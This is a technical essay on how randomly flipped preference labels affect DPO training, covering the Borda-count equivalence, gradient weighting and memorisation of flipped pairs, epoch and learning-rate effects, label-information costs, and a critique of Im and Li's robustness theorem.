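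Comparing every pair removes the problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that influences a label but is missing from the data the model sees. It proves that if a dataset compares all pairs of responses equally often, and the reward can take any value for each response, a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data ranks responses by their average probability of winning against the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

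Whether a label was flipped is a kind of hidden context, so the theorem covers random flips. A flip rate of $e$ changes each win probability from $p$ to $e+(1-2e)p$. A response's average win probability across opponents changes by the same formula, which preserves order when $e<0.5$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent, so the order by average win probability before flipping matches the order by true reward. Random flips therefore cannot reverse any ordering in this setting.

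When all six pairs of the same four answers are compared equally often and 20% of labels are flipped, the fitted reward for A is 0.40 higher than for B. The policy at $\beta=0.1$ then produces A 98% of the time. It produced A 9% of the time when the dataset had only three of the six comparisons, with the same flip rate and true rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on a trained model. Each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility equalled the number. Above 0.8, its utility was either zero or twice the number, with equal probability. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utility. The researchers also prove that a fit can misorder two alternatives even when most of the labels on every pair favour the alternative with the higher average utility. Random flips are safer than hidden context in general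 because they change every average win probability by the same formula.

Most preference datasets hold only one pair per prompt, so the theorem is a better reason to collect several comparisons per prompt than to trust existing data.

### Rewards built from features

With one pair per prompt, DPO can apply what it learns from one prompt to others only through features that responses share. This is explicit in the log-linear policy class that Chowdhury and colleagues analyse, where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. The implicit reward is therefore also a weighted sum, and training adjusts the weights.

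Luo and colleagues' result, that flips independent of the features shrink these weights without changing their direction if the features are rotationally symmetric, rests on work by Brillinger (1982) and by Li and Duan (1989). The reason is short. Let $\phi$ be the difference in features between two responses, $w$ the true weights, and $v=w\cdot\phi$ the true reward gap. If DPO's weights are $c\,w$ for some number $c$, the slope of the expected loss is

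$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(cv)-q(v)\right)\phi\right]$$

where $q(v)$ is the recorded preference probability for a gap of $v$. The inner bracket depends on the features only through $v$. Now average $\phi$ over all the pairs that have the same gap. With rotational symmetry, everything perpendicular to $w$ cancels, so the slope points along $w$, and a suitable $c$ makes it zero. The loss is convex in the weights, so this point is the minimum. Features with a joint normal distribution give the same result even if they are correlated, because the average of $\phi$ is then a fixed vector multiplied by $v$, and a single $c$ removes every component of the slope.

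Under these conditions the equivalence with a larger beta is exact for gaps of every size, but the factor is $c$ instead of $1-2e$. If the true gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, a flip rate of 20% gives $c=0.42$. A beta of 0.1 then behaves like 0.24 on every prompt, and lowering beta to 0.042 recovers the policy that clean labels would give at 0.1. Luo and colleagues expect the result to carry over to large samples but do not prove it.

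Without symmetry, the direction can change. Suppose accuracy and clarity each add one unit of reward per point, and some pairs in the dataset differ only in accuracy, by 4 points, while the rest differ only in clarity, by 1 point. With 20% flips, the margins shrink to 1.32 and 0.57. DPO's implicit reward is then 0.33 per point of accuracy and 0.57 per point of clarity, although the two are worth the same. It is therefore higher for a response with 2 extra points of clarity than for one with 3 extra points of accuracy, by 1.14 to 0.99. Random flips thus favour the quality that differs less within pairs.

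Long and Servedio proved a worst-case theorem in 2010 about classifiers that score each example by a weighted sum of features and are trained by minimising a convex potential, a family of loss functions that includes the logistic loss. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem for every flip rate strictly between 0 and one half. For each such rate, there is a dataset that some weighted sum classifies perfectly with a positive margin, but on which training with flipped labels does no better than guessing. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) notes that this can happen with only two features and that logistic regression is among the affected methods. DPO with a log-linear policy is a logistic regression on feature differences, so the same worst case applies to it.

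The theorem uses a dataset built to cause the failure, and the failure depends on a scoring rule too simple to fit the flipped labels. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) notes that with a sufficiently rich class of functions, the usual losses give the same classifications as a linear loss, which random flips do not affect. A language model is much richer than a weighted sum of two features, so a collapse to guessing is unlikely. But even a reward that can take any value for each response must have margins that add up across pairs, and that constraint was enough to reverse A and B.

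### When the policy class is too small

DPO can also fail to fit its data even when no labels are flipped. Its derivation assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then learns the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the network can express. As in Pukdee and colleagues' result, "closest" means the smallest KL divergence over the pairs, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons.

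The example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta=0$. It can make the second-best response more likely only by making the best one less likely. If the dataset mostly compares the second-best response with the worst, DPO fits the reward gap between those two by increasing $\theta$.

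Even with unlimited clean labels, $\theta$ settles near 1 at $\beta=1$ when nearly all comparisons are of this kind. The best response falls from 33% to 9% of the output, and the second-best rises to 67%. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.85, below that of the reference policy.

Random flips slightly reduce the damage. At a flip rate of 20%, $\theta$ settles at 0.57 instead of 1, the best response keeps 17% of the output, and the average reward is 1.87. Flip rates below one half cannot change the sign of $\theta$ either. At $\theta=0$, each comparison pulls on $\theta$ in proportion to $q-\tfrac12$, and flips multiply every pull by $1-2e$, so the sum of the pulls keeps its sign. At any of these flip rates, the policy moves the wrong way if the dataset compares the second-best response with the worst more than 3.65 times as often as it makes each of the other two comparisons.

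When the policy has more than one parameter, flipped labels can change the direction it moves as well as the distance, as the accuracy and clarity example shows. A small policy class and flipped labels then each distort the compromise, and both make the outcome depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that, given the same limited policy, RLHF would never push the average reward below the reference if its reward model is accurate. Flipped labels make that condition less likely to hold, because the reward model learns from them too. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues also relies on a linear approximation that is accurate when beta is large and the policy stays near the reference, but Luo and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.01 and Lin and colleagues with 0.03. The three-response example does not need the approximation, because its implicit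 reward is exactly linear in $\theta$.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modification of DPO that adds a trainable correction to the reward of each response in the training data. A penalty pushes these corrections toward values that would not change the policy RLHF produces, so the loss can account for reward differences that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench v2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. AuxDPO scored 66.7 against DPO's 56.0 in the in-distribution setting, and 32.4 against 14.3 out of distribution.

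Those gains suggest that limited policy classes matter in practice, but they may not all come from fixing misspecification. AuxDPO's corrections give every training pair its own adjustable margin shift. R3M, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, uses a similar shift to absorb wrong labels, so AuxDPO may also be absorbing some of the label errors in UltraFeedback.

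## What a flipped pair does to the gradient during training

The margins calculated so far are those DPO reaches with unlimited labels and training. In practice, training runs for a limited number of steps, usually with one label per pair, and flipped labels affect each step.

### The weight on each pair

Training moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Let $y_1$ be the better response of a pair. If the dataset records it correctly, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$ and its gradient is

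$$-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u,\qquad \nabla_\theta u=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}$$

The reference policy drops out of $\nabla_\theta u$ because it is frozen. The vector $\nabla_\theta u$ is the direction in which the margin grows fastest, and $\sigma(-u)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues describe this weight as one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. Every margin is 0 before training, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A correctly labelled pair's weight falls to about 0.05 once its margin reaches 3.

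If the label is flipped, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-u)$ and its gradient is $+\sigma(u)\,\nabla_\theta u$. This has the opposite direction and a different weight, which is largest when the model is most confident in the correct answer. Since $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$, the flip changes the pair's gradient by exactly

$$\sigma(u)\,\nabla_\theta u+\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u=\nabla_\theta u$$

For log-linear policies, $\nabla_\theta u$ is beta times the difference between the two responses' features. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the fact that this vector does not depend on $\theta$, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training. In a neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient by $\nabla_\theta u$ at each step, but $\nabla_\theta u$ depends on the current parameters, so the shift changes as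 the network learns.

Flipping a pair's label removes a correct gradient term of weight $\sigma(-u)$ and adds a wrong one of weight $\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the implicit reward margin under the correct label. The two weights are equal at the first step, when $u = 0$. At $u = 3$, the removed term has weight 0.05 and the added term has weight 0.95, so late in training nearly all the harm comes from the added term.

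*PORT* (2026) defines gradient bias as the difference between the gradients on noisy and noise-free labels. For a log-linear policy with a given set of flipped pairs, this bias is a fixed vector. The noise-free gradient shrinks as the policy fits the correct labels, but the bias doesn't, so training converges where the two cancel.

### Where the pushes balance

Suppose the model treats a large group of pairs alike, so that they all have the same margin, and each pair has one clearly correct answer. Training on clean labels has raised the margin to 3, and training then continues on labels with 10% random flips. Averaged over all pairs, the correct labels push the margin up with a weight of $0.9\times0.047=0.043$, and the flipped labels push it down with a weight of $0.1\times0.953=0.095$. The downward push is more than twice as strong, so the margin falls.

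| Margin $u$ | Upward push, correct labels | Downward push, flipped labels | Net push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 | +0.400 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.073 | +0.169 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.088 | +0.019 |
| 2.2 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.095 | −0.053 |

The gradients from correctly labeled and flipped pairs cancel when the margin is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, so training at this flip rate cannot hold the margin above that value. A margin that starts at 0 rises to 2.2 and stops.

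This example assumes that no annotator would honestly choose the worse response. If the true gap is 3, about 5% of honest labels favour the worse response, and they push the margin down just as flipped labels do. Without flips, the balance point is exactly 3, because the few labels favouring the worse response each have a weight of 0.95 and offset the many others, which each have a weight of 0.05. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers the balance point to 1.83.

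Liang and colleagues warn that DPO's weighting is risky when a label is wrong, because the weight is largest where the implicit reward contradicts the label. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues on similar grounds that DPO is prone to overfitting mislabelled pairs. Both are right about the mechanism, but DPO needs this weighting to learn how strong a preference is. With less weight on the honest minority labels, the margin in the example would rise above the true gap of 3. Liang and colleagues add a term that reduces the weight on contradicted labels. Optimized on its own, that term gives the majority's response a preference probability of 1, however narrow the majority.

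The weights are also much more even on close pairs. If annotators prefer the better response 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, the margin settles at 0.16, where a label for the better response has a weight of 0.46 and a label against it has a weight of 0.54. Each flip on such a pair pushes only slightly harder than a correct label, so the damage comes from how many flips there are.

### When each pair has one label

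Averaging requires several labels to act on the same margin, but most pairs have only one. If that label is flipped and no other pair affects the margin, the gradient always pushes the margin down. The push weakens as the margin becomes more negative but never reaches zero, so the margin has no equilibrium value.

The speed of this memorisation is easy to work out. Let $h$ be the learning rate times the squared length of $\nabla_\theta u$, and treat it as constant. Each small step moves an isolated pair's margin by $h$ times its weight, and the number of steps needed to reach a margin of size $m$ is about

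$$\frac{m+e^m-1}{h}$$

Reaching a margin of 1 takes $2.7/h$ steps, a margin of 2 takes $8.4/h$, and a margin of 3 takes $22/h$. A correctly labelled pair reaches $+3$ in the same number of steps as a flipped one reaches $-3$, so DPO learns wrong labels as fast as right ones when each pair is trained in isolation.

In a real network, a step on pair $i$ also changes the margin of pair $j$, by an amount proportional to the weight of pair $i$ times the inner product $\nabla_\theta u_i\cdot\nabla_\theta u_j$. If two pairs both contrast a polite answer with a rude one, their gradients probably point in similar directions, and a correct label on one pair counteracts a flipped label on the other. If the inner product is near zero, each pair's margin follows its own label. A log-linear policy with 50 features and thousands of pairs has too few parameters to fit each label separately, so it has to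 average across pairs. A language model has enough parameters either to average across pairs or to fit individual labels, including flipped ones.

A toy calculation shows how the two processes interact. Suppose each pair's margin is the sum of a shared part, which every pair's label moves, and a private part, which only its own label moves. Suppose also that the shared part changes much faster. With clear-cut answers and 10% flips, the shared part first settles at 2.2. Flipped pairs then have nine times the gradient weight of correct ones, so their private parts move nine times as fast. When the margin on the flipped pairs reaches 0, their private part is −2.55, while that of the correct pairs is only 0.28.

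Meanwhile the shared part has risen from 2.2 to 2.55, because the gradients from flipped pairs lower it less as the model memorises their labels. A new pair, which has no private part, would therefore get a larger margin than before memorisation. The model does worse on the flipped training pairs and better on all other pairs. But a real network has no strictly private parameters, so fitting a wrong label also lowers the margin on any new pair that resembles the flipped one, and this may outweigh the benefit.

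*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic from partly wrong answers can fit the wrong labels before the right ones. These were not language models trained with DPO. When every update used the whole dataset, the networks memorised noisy labels faster than clean ones in the first epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), and the gap was wider at lower noise rates. In the toy calculation, the ratio of the two speeds likewise falls from 9 at 10% flips to 4 at 20%. At the very start of DPO training, however, all pairs have equal weight, so flipped labels have no advantage.

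More training on the same labels cannot show which ones to ignore. Luo and colleagues prove that when half of the labels are flipped at random and a fixed share of the pairs have reward gaps below some constant, no method can identify every flip from one annotation per pair. Identifying every flip becomes possible once every gap exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, that is a gap of about 10, at which an honest annotator would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 times.

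### Epochs, early stopping and learning rate

At the first step, random flips do not misdirect training on average. The expected gradient for a pair is $(\sigma(u)-q)\,\nabla_\theta u$, and since every margin is 0, this equals

$$-(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\nabla_\theta u$$

which is the gradient for faithful labels multiplied by $1-2e$. The result holds for any network. It stops being exact as soon as the margins differ from zero, because each pair's weights then depend on its margin. Flips therefore slow training at first, and distort its direction later.

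This is an argument for early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. But the resulting policy resembles one from stopping early on clean labels, which has errors of its own. In the earlier example, a point of accuracy is worth the same as a point of clarity, but the accuracy pairs differ by 4 points and the clarity pairs by 1. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the first step raises the weight on accuracy about eight times as much as the weight on clarity, with or without flips. Stopping early therefore gives accuracy too much weight relative to clarity, whereas full training on flipped labels gives it too little.

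The number of epochs determines how often the model sees the same wrong labels. During the first epoch, the margin on a pair reflects only what the model has learned from other pairs, because it has not yet seen this one. A second epoch over 20,000 pairs with 10% flips repeats the same 2,000 wrong labels, which makes the model more likely to memorise them. Using 20,000 new pairs with the same flip rate instead would add about 2,000 wrong labels on different pairs, and their effects would tend to average out.

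When steps are small, the result of training depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the rate has much the same effect as stopping halfway. Near the margin's balance point with 10% flips, a correct label raises the shared margin by $0.1h$ and a flipped one lowers it by $0.9h$. With large steps, the final margin therefore depends heavily on whether a flipped label happened to come near the end. Lowering the rate towards the end of training, as Luo and colleagues did, makes the final margin an average over more labels.

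Beta affects how soon the weights separate. If training changes the policy's log-odds between two responses by 100, the margin changes by 10 at $\beta=0.1$ but by 1 at $\beta=0.01$. With a small beta, the policy can change a lot while most weights are still near one half, so flipped labels mainly cancel correct ones rather than dominate the gradient.

### What training runs have measured

Liang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, trained Llama-2-7B on it, and compared DPO's losses on the flipped and correctly labelled pairs. The two loss distributions were similar, and the gap between them narrowed from the first epoch to the second. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest DPO loss, about 34% were flipped, compared with 60% when they used their own loss.

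The narrowing fits memorisation, but Liang and colleagues calculated the second-epoch losses with the first-epoch model as the reference, so these losses reflect only what changed during the second epoch. The model apparently moved about as far towards wrong labels as towards right ones in that epoch, though the distributions would look just as similar if it had barely moved on either kind of pair.

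They also explain the overlap in the first epoch. A flipped pair is certain to have a larger loss than a correct one only if the model's predicted probabilities are close enough to their final values. If 30% of labels are flipped and annotators would split 60 to 40 on a pair, the predictions must be within 4 percentage points of those values. A pair's weight depends only on its loss, so a model that has not yet converged gives flipped and correct pairs similar weights. The contrast between 0.95 and 0.05 in the worked example requires clear-cut pairs and large margins.

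Luo and colleagues measured how a second epoch changes the result at different flip rates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, at $\beta=0.01$, with three random seeds per setting. They reported preference accuracy on held-out pairs without injected flips. They also reported each policy's win rate, as judged by a reward model, against a policy trained with DPO for two epochs without injected flips.

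| Flip rate | Accuracy, 1 epoch | Accuracy, 2 epochs | Win rate, 1 epoch | Win rate, 2 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 64.7% | 66.7% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 30.1% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 26.4% | 34.5% |

After one epoch, flips had not lowered accuracy, as one would expect if they mainly slow training at first. The second epoch raised accuracy by 2 points without injected flips, left it unchanged with 10% injected flips, and lowered it slightly with 20% and 30%. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the drops are less than a point, and accuracy varied by up to 0.4 points between seeds.

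The second epoch still raised the win rate at every flip rate, by about 12 points at flip rates up to 20% and by 8 points at 30%. I suspect most of this gain came from moving the policy further from the reference in directions it had already learned. Stopping after one epoch would have kept the implicit reward more accurate but produced worse text.

Liang and colleagues found the opposite for win rates on TL;DR, where GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. Without injected flips, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49.0% after one epoch of DPO to 53.6% after two. With 20% flips, it fell from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three, and Mistral-7B's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Because the two studies differ in model size, task and judge, they do not show which of these determines whether extra epochs help. Still, a number of epochs chosen on clean data can be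 too many for noisy data.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, ran DPO on Pythia-2.8B for three epochs and measured how much of each batch's "gradient energy" came from the top 30% of pairs. This share rose during training, while the margin and accuracy on validation pairs stagnated or got worse. They call this gradient dominance and treat it as a failure of DPO under imperfect labels.

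Flipped labels would produce such concentration. In the worked example at a margin of 3, the 10% of pairs that are flipped account for 98% of the summed squared weights. Clean data would also produce some concentration, because pairs lose weight once the model has fitted them, while difficult pairs and pairs whose labels reflect a sincere minority preference keep theirs. Liu and colleagues' measurements don't separate flipped pairs from correct ones, so they can't show how much of the concentration comes from flips.

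If a loss prevents the model from memorising flipped pairs, their margins might become clearly negative. Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts. After one epoch, 17–42% of the pairs it flagged were really flipped, depending on the flip rate, and after two epochs this rose to 24–50%. Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to sharper margins in the second epoch, but the two runs also used different flagging thresholds.

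Even if the model memorises a flipped label, the policy may not come to prefer the worse response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed Pythia-2.8B through five epochs of DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked which response in each training pair the policy gave the higher probability. Before the model began to overfit, DPO rarely changed that order and mostly widened margins on pairs already in the labelled order. Fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the opposite order switched to the labelled one.

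A flipped label can reverse the implicit reward's ranking of a pair without reversing the policy's, because the policy's ranking also depends on the reference model's odds. Suppose the reference model makes the better response more probable by a factor of $e^{20}$. At $\beta=0.1$, the flipped label reverses the policy's ranking only if it pushes the implicit reward margin below −2. By the formula for isolated pairs, reaching −2 takes about three times as many steps as reaching −1. While the margin is between 0 and −2, the implicit reward favors the worse response, but the policy still produces the better one more often.

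## How much data it takes to keep the right ordering

With limited labels, random flips can reverse the sign of a reward margin even when the flip rate is well below one half. Suppose annotators prefer the better of two answers 55% of the time. In 100 unflipped labels, the worse answer gets the majority about 13% of the time. A flip rate of 30% lowers the recorded preference probability to 52%, and the worse answer then gets the majority about 31% of the time.

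More labels reduce the variance of DPO's margin but not its bias, which is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For a true gap of 1 and a flip rate of 20%, the margin tends toward 0.57, a bias of 0.43. With 100 labels on the pair, the margin also has a standard error of about 0.21. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.02, but the bias is still 0.43.

When nothing else constrains a margin, the bias changes its size but never its sign, so only variance can reverse the ordering. Bias can also reverse it when comparisons share rewards. In the four-answer example, DPO ranks B above A although A is better, and more labels on the same three comparisons would only make the wrong order more certain.

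### What one label is worth

The Fisher information of a label measures how precisely it pins down the true gap $D$. If each label carries information $I$, the best estimate from $n$ labels has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$, so halving the information doubles the number of labels needed. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$,

$$I=\frac{(dq/dD)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Since $q=e+(1-2e)p$ and the slope of $p$ in $D$ is $p(1-p)$, the slope of $q$ is $(1-2e)\,p(1-p)$. At a gap of zero, both $p$ and $q$ are one half, which gives

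$$I=\frac{(1-2e)^2}{4}$$

Without flips, each label carries $1/4$ unit of information. Random flips at rate $e$ multiply that information by $(1-2e)^2$. Flips shrink the better answer's lead by a factor of $1-2e$, and this factor is squared because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. A flip rate of 20% therefore requires about 2.8 times as many labels as no flips, and 30% requires about 6.3 times as many.

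The ordering follows the same rule when the gap is small. If DPO can fit a pair's margin freely, its sign matches the majority of the recorded labels. The last two columns below show how many labels are needed for this majority to be correct 95% of the time, using the normal approximation.

| Flip rate | Information per label near $D=0$, relative to an honest label | Labels needed, $D=0.2$ | Labels needed, $D=0.5$ |
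| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 270 | 42 |
| 10% | 64% | 423 | 68 |
| 20% | 36% | 754 | 123 |
| 30% | 16% | 1,700 | 279 |
| 40% | 4% | 6,810 | 1,120 |

Reducing the flip rate from 30% to 20% helps as much here as collecting 2.25 times as many labels. Few datasets have hundreds of labels on one pair, so the counts make most sense as totals across similar pairs whose margins move together.

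Flips increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor on clear-cut pairs than on close ones. With a gap of 4 and 20% flips, it takes a majority vote of 11 labels to match the accuracy of one unflipped label. Estimating the size of that gap to a given precision takes 26 times as many labels as it would without flips, even with a method that corrects for the flip rate. But 11 labels is still a small number, and most of the labels a dataset needs for correct ordering go to close pairs, where flips multiply the number needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$.

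### Im and Li's guarantee for short training

A language model learns a direction in feature space from all the pairs together and applies it to new prompts, so how well it orders new pairs depends on how much the flipped labels change that direction. Im and Li analyse this for three losses. DPO applies $-\log\sigma(u)$ to the margin $u$ in favour of the recorded winner, IPO applies $(u-\tfrac12)^2$, and SLiC applies $\max(0,1-u)$. They measure error as the share of new pairs in which the margin in favour of the correct answer is zero or less, which is one minus preference accuracy.

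In this model, every prompt has the same two possible answers, each a single token. One answer is correct for "positive" prompts and the other for "negative" prompts. The network turns each prompt into a feature vector of length 1 with $d$ components, and training adjusts only the last layer. The feature vectors of each group follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density at $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\gamma d\,\mu\cdot x/2)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean direction and $\gamma$ sets how tightly the vectors cluster around it. The angle between the two mean directions is $2\phi$. The groups are easier to separate when $\gamma$ or this angle is larger.

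The theorem states that if training is short enough and the groups are far enough apart, then with high probability the error is at most

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$, at every flip rate up to

$$\frac12-K\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training pairs and $K$ depends on the separation. The flip rate does not appear in the bound on the error. It only has to stay a certain distance from one half, and that distance shrinks as the dataset grows. Turned round, the formula requires $n$ to grow roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, the same exchange rate as the information calculation.

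Im and Li also prove that the expected error is exactly one half at $e=0.5$ and that the error curve has an inflection point there, so the curve is nearly straight around that point. The proof uses the fact that flipping labels with probability $1-e$ produces each possible dataset as often as flipping with probability $e$ produces the same dataset with every label reversed. Reversing every label changes the sign of the margins, so the error at $1-e$ is one minus the error at $e$. This result holds for any sample size and any separation, but it relies on margins that are linear in the trained weights, so it's only approximate when training adjusts every layer.

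### Why accuracy holds and then falls

A rough calculation explains the shape of the curve. On the first gradient step every pair has the same weight, so the learned direction is the sum of the training prompts' feature vectors, with signs set by their recorded labels. Let $a$ be half the distance between the two groups' average feature vectors. On a new prompt, the learned direction gives an average signal of $(1-2e)a^2$ towards the correct answer.

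Two kinds of random error compete with this signal. The new prompt's own scatter around its group average has a standard deviation of $(1-2e)a/\sqrt d$ along the learned direction. Chance patterns in the training set add an error with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{nd}$. Flips shrink the signal and the first error by the same factor, and leave the second unchanged. The ratio of signal to total error is

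$$z=\frac{a\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1}{n(1-2e)^2a^2}}}$$

and the accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The flip rate enters only through $n(1-2e)^2$, so a dataset of $n$ pairs with random flips orders new pairs as well as $n(1-2e)^2$ clean pairs would.

The approximation works best for weakly clustered groups. The table applies it to one of the settings that Im and Li simulated, with $d=512$, $\gamma=1/8$ and an angle of 120 degrees, for which $a$ is about 0.054. They used 2,000 pairs, and the other two columns show the effect of changing the sample size. All the figures are calculated rather than measured.

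| Flip rate | 200 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77% | 87% | 89% |
| 10% | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| 20% | 69% | 84% | 88% |
| 30% | 64% | 80% | 88% |
| 40% | 57% | 70% | 85% |
| 45% | 54% | 61% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 20,000 pairs, accuracy barely changes until 40% of the labels are wrong, then falls by 35 points as the flip rate rises from 40% to 50%. With 200 pairs, accuracy declines from the start. At a flip rate of $e = 0.45$, $(1-2e)^2$ is 0.01, so 20,000 pairs give the same 77% accuracy as 200 clean pairs.

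No amount of data raises accuracy above 89% in this setting, because the two groups overlap. At $\gamma=1/2$ the overlap nearly disappears and the limit is practically 100%. Greater separation therefore raises the accuracy that clean data can reach and lets the model maintain that accuracy at higher flip rates. Accuracy then falls more steeply as $e$ approaches 0.5, because every curve has to reach 50% there.

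### Conditions no real dataset meets

The theorem's conditions are much stricter than its main formula suggests. The formal version requires

$$\cos\phi+2\sqrt\delta<\frac{\gamma}{5(\gamma+2)}$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the boundary between the two answers can turn after the first step. The right-hand side is always below $1/5$, so the two mean directions must be at least 157 degrees apart, almost opposite.

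The guarantee also requires $\tan\phi\le\sqrt{\log n}$. An angle that wide has a tangent above 4.9, so $\log n$ must exceed 24 and $n$ must exceed 26 billion. This condition may be an artefact of the proof, but dropping it would not help much. With exactly opposite directions and perfectly clustered features, $K$ is still about 400, and the guarantee would need around 10 million pairs even with clean labels.

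The limit on training time is just as tight. Since $2\sqrt\delta$ must be below $1/5$, $\delta$ is below 0.01. For DPO, training within this limit keeps every margin below about 0.01, so the model's predicted preference probabilities stay between 49.75% and 50.25%. At that stage, flipped and correct pairs have practically equal gradient weights, and the model hasn't begun to memorise individual labels. Real DPO runs go well past a margin of 0.01, although Im and Li describe their analysis as closer to practice than theories of fully converged models, because developers usually fine-tune for a limited number of steps.

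One step in the proof also appears to be wrong. It averages $n/2$ feature vectors and bounds the component perpendicular to the mean direction by $4/n$, but the average of that many independent, mean-zero vectors has length of order $1/\sqrt n$. For 2,000 weakly clustered pairs, that length is about 0.03, while the proof's bound is 0.002. The calculation in the previous section uses the larger value and still gives a safe distance from one half of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a repaired proof would probably keep the theorem's scaling and change its constants.

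What survives is the prediction about shape: a plateau that widens with data and separation, followed by a nearly straight fall.

### Simulations and Llama runs

Im and Li first tested this prediction on simulated features in 512 dimensions. They trained a linear model with two outputs for 10 epochs under each of the three losses, raising the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025. They measured accuracy on 2,000 test samples and averaged it over 100 runs. They varied $\gamma$ from 1/8 to 2 with $n$ fixed at 2,000, and separately compared 200, 600 and 2,000 samples with $\gamma$ fixed at 1/2.

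Accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates and almost linearly near one half. It stayed close to its clean value up to higher flip rates when the features were more clustered or there were more samples. The angle of 120 degrees puts all these runs outside the theorem's conditions, so they don't test the bound, but they show that the same pattern appears under much milder conditions for all three losses. Because the simulations change one property at a time, they are good evidence that clustering and sample size cause the difference.

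The language-model experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Anthropic's model-written evaluation datasets, where each example concerns a statement that a given persona would or would not endorse. Im and Li chose these datasets over HH-RLHF because their labels are cleaner to begin with. They first checked whether the model's features fit the assumed distribution. The final-layer vectors had an average length of 139.6, with a standard deviation under 1% of that average, and the average cosine between a vector and its group's mean was 0.96. These measurements support the assumptions of constant length and tight clustering, but they do not test whether the scatter around each mean is symmetric.

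They then fine-tuned all the model's parameters on two behaviours, "desire to remove safety precautions" and "willingness to make acausal trades". The flip rate rose from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, with 10 runs per setting, $\beta=0.1$ and 10% of the data held out for testing. (The paper's main text gives one epoch of training, and its table of hyperparameters gives two.)

The second behaviour has the larger distance between its groups' mean vectors. A second set of experiments roughly indicates how much easier it is. Im and Li used a linear classifier on the features as the true reward and divided its reward gaps by a number $\omega$ until a chosen share of labels changed. Changing 20% of the labels required an $\omega$ of 3.7 for the first behaviour and 20.3 for the second. By this measure, typical reward gaps were five to six times as large for the second behaviour.

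Accuracy on the first behaviour soon began to fall almost linearly as the flip rate rose. Accuracy on the second stayed steady until a higher flip rate, then fell more steeply. Both results match the prediction and show that the pattern can persist when the whole network is trained. But with only two behaviours, any other difference between them could explain the results. The responses were also at most six tokens long, so each run tests whether a model can sort statements into two groups, which is much easier than ranking two long answers to an open question.

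Im and Li suggest that developers measure clustering and separation in their own data before deciding whether they need a noise-robust loss. Flipped labels also distort that measurement. If the two groups are equally large, a fraction $e$ of each recorded group comes from the other, and the distance between the recorded averages is $1-2e$ times the true distance. At a flip rate of 30%, a developer would measure 40% of the real separation. The data would look more vulnerable than they are, so the error is on the cautious side.

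### A bound for the corrected loss

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a different kind of result, about the size of the rewards and the quality of the policy as well as the order. It applies to rDPO, their version of the DPO loss, which reweights the two possible labels so that flips cancel out on average. For a log-linear policy with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ pairs, the distance between the learned and the optimal parameters is of order

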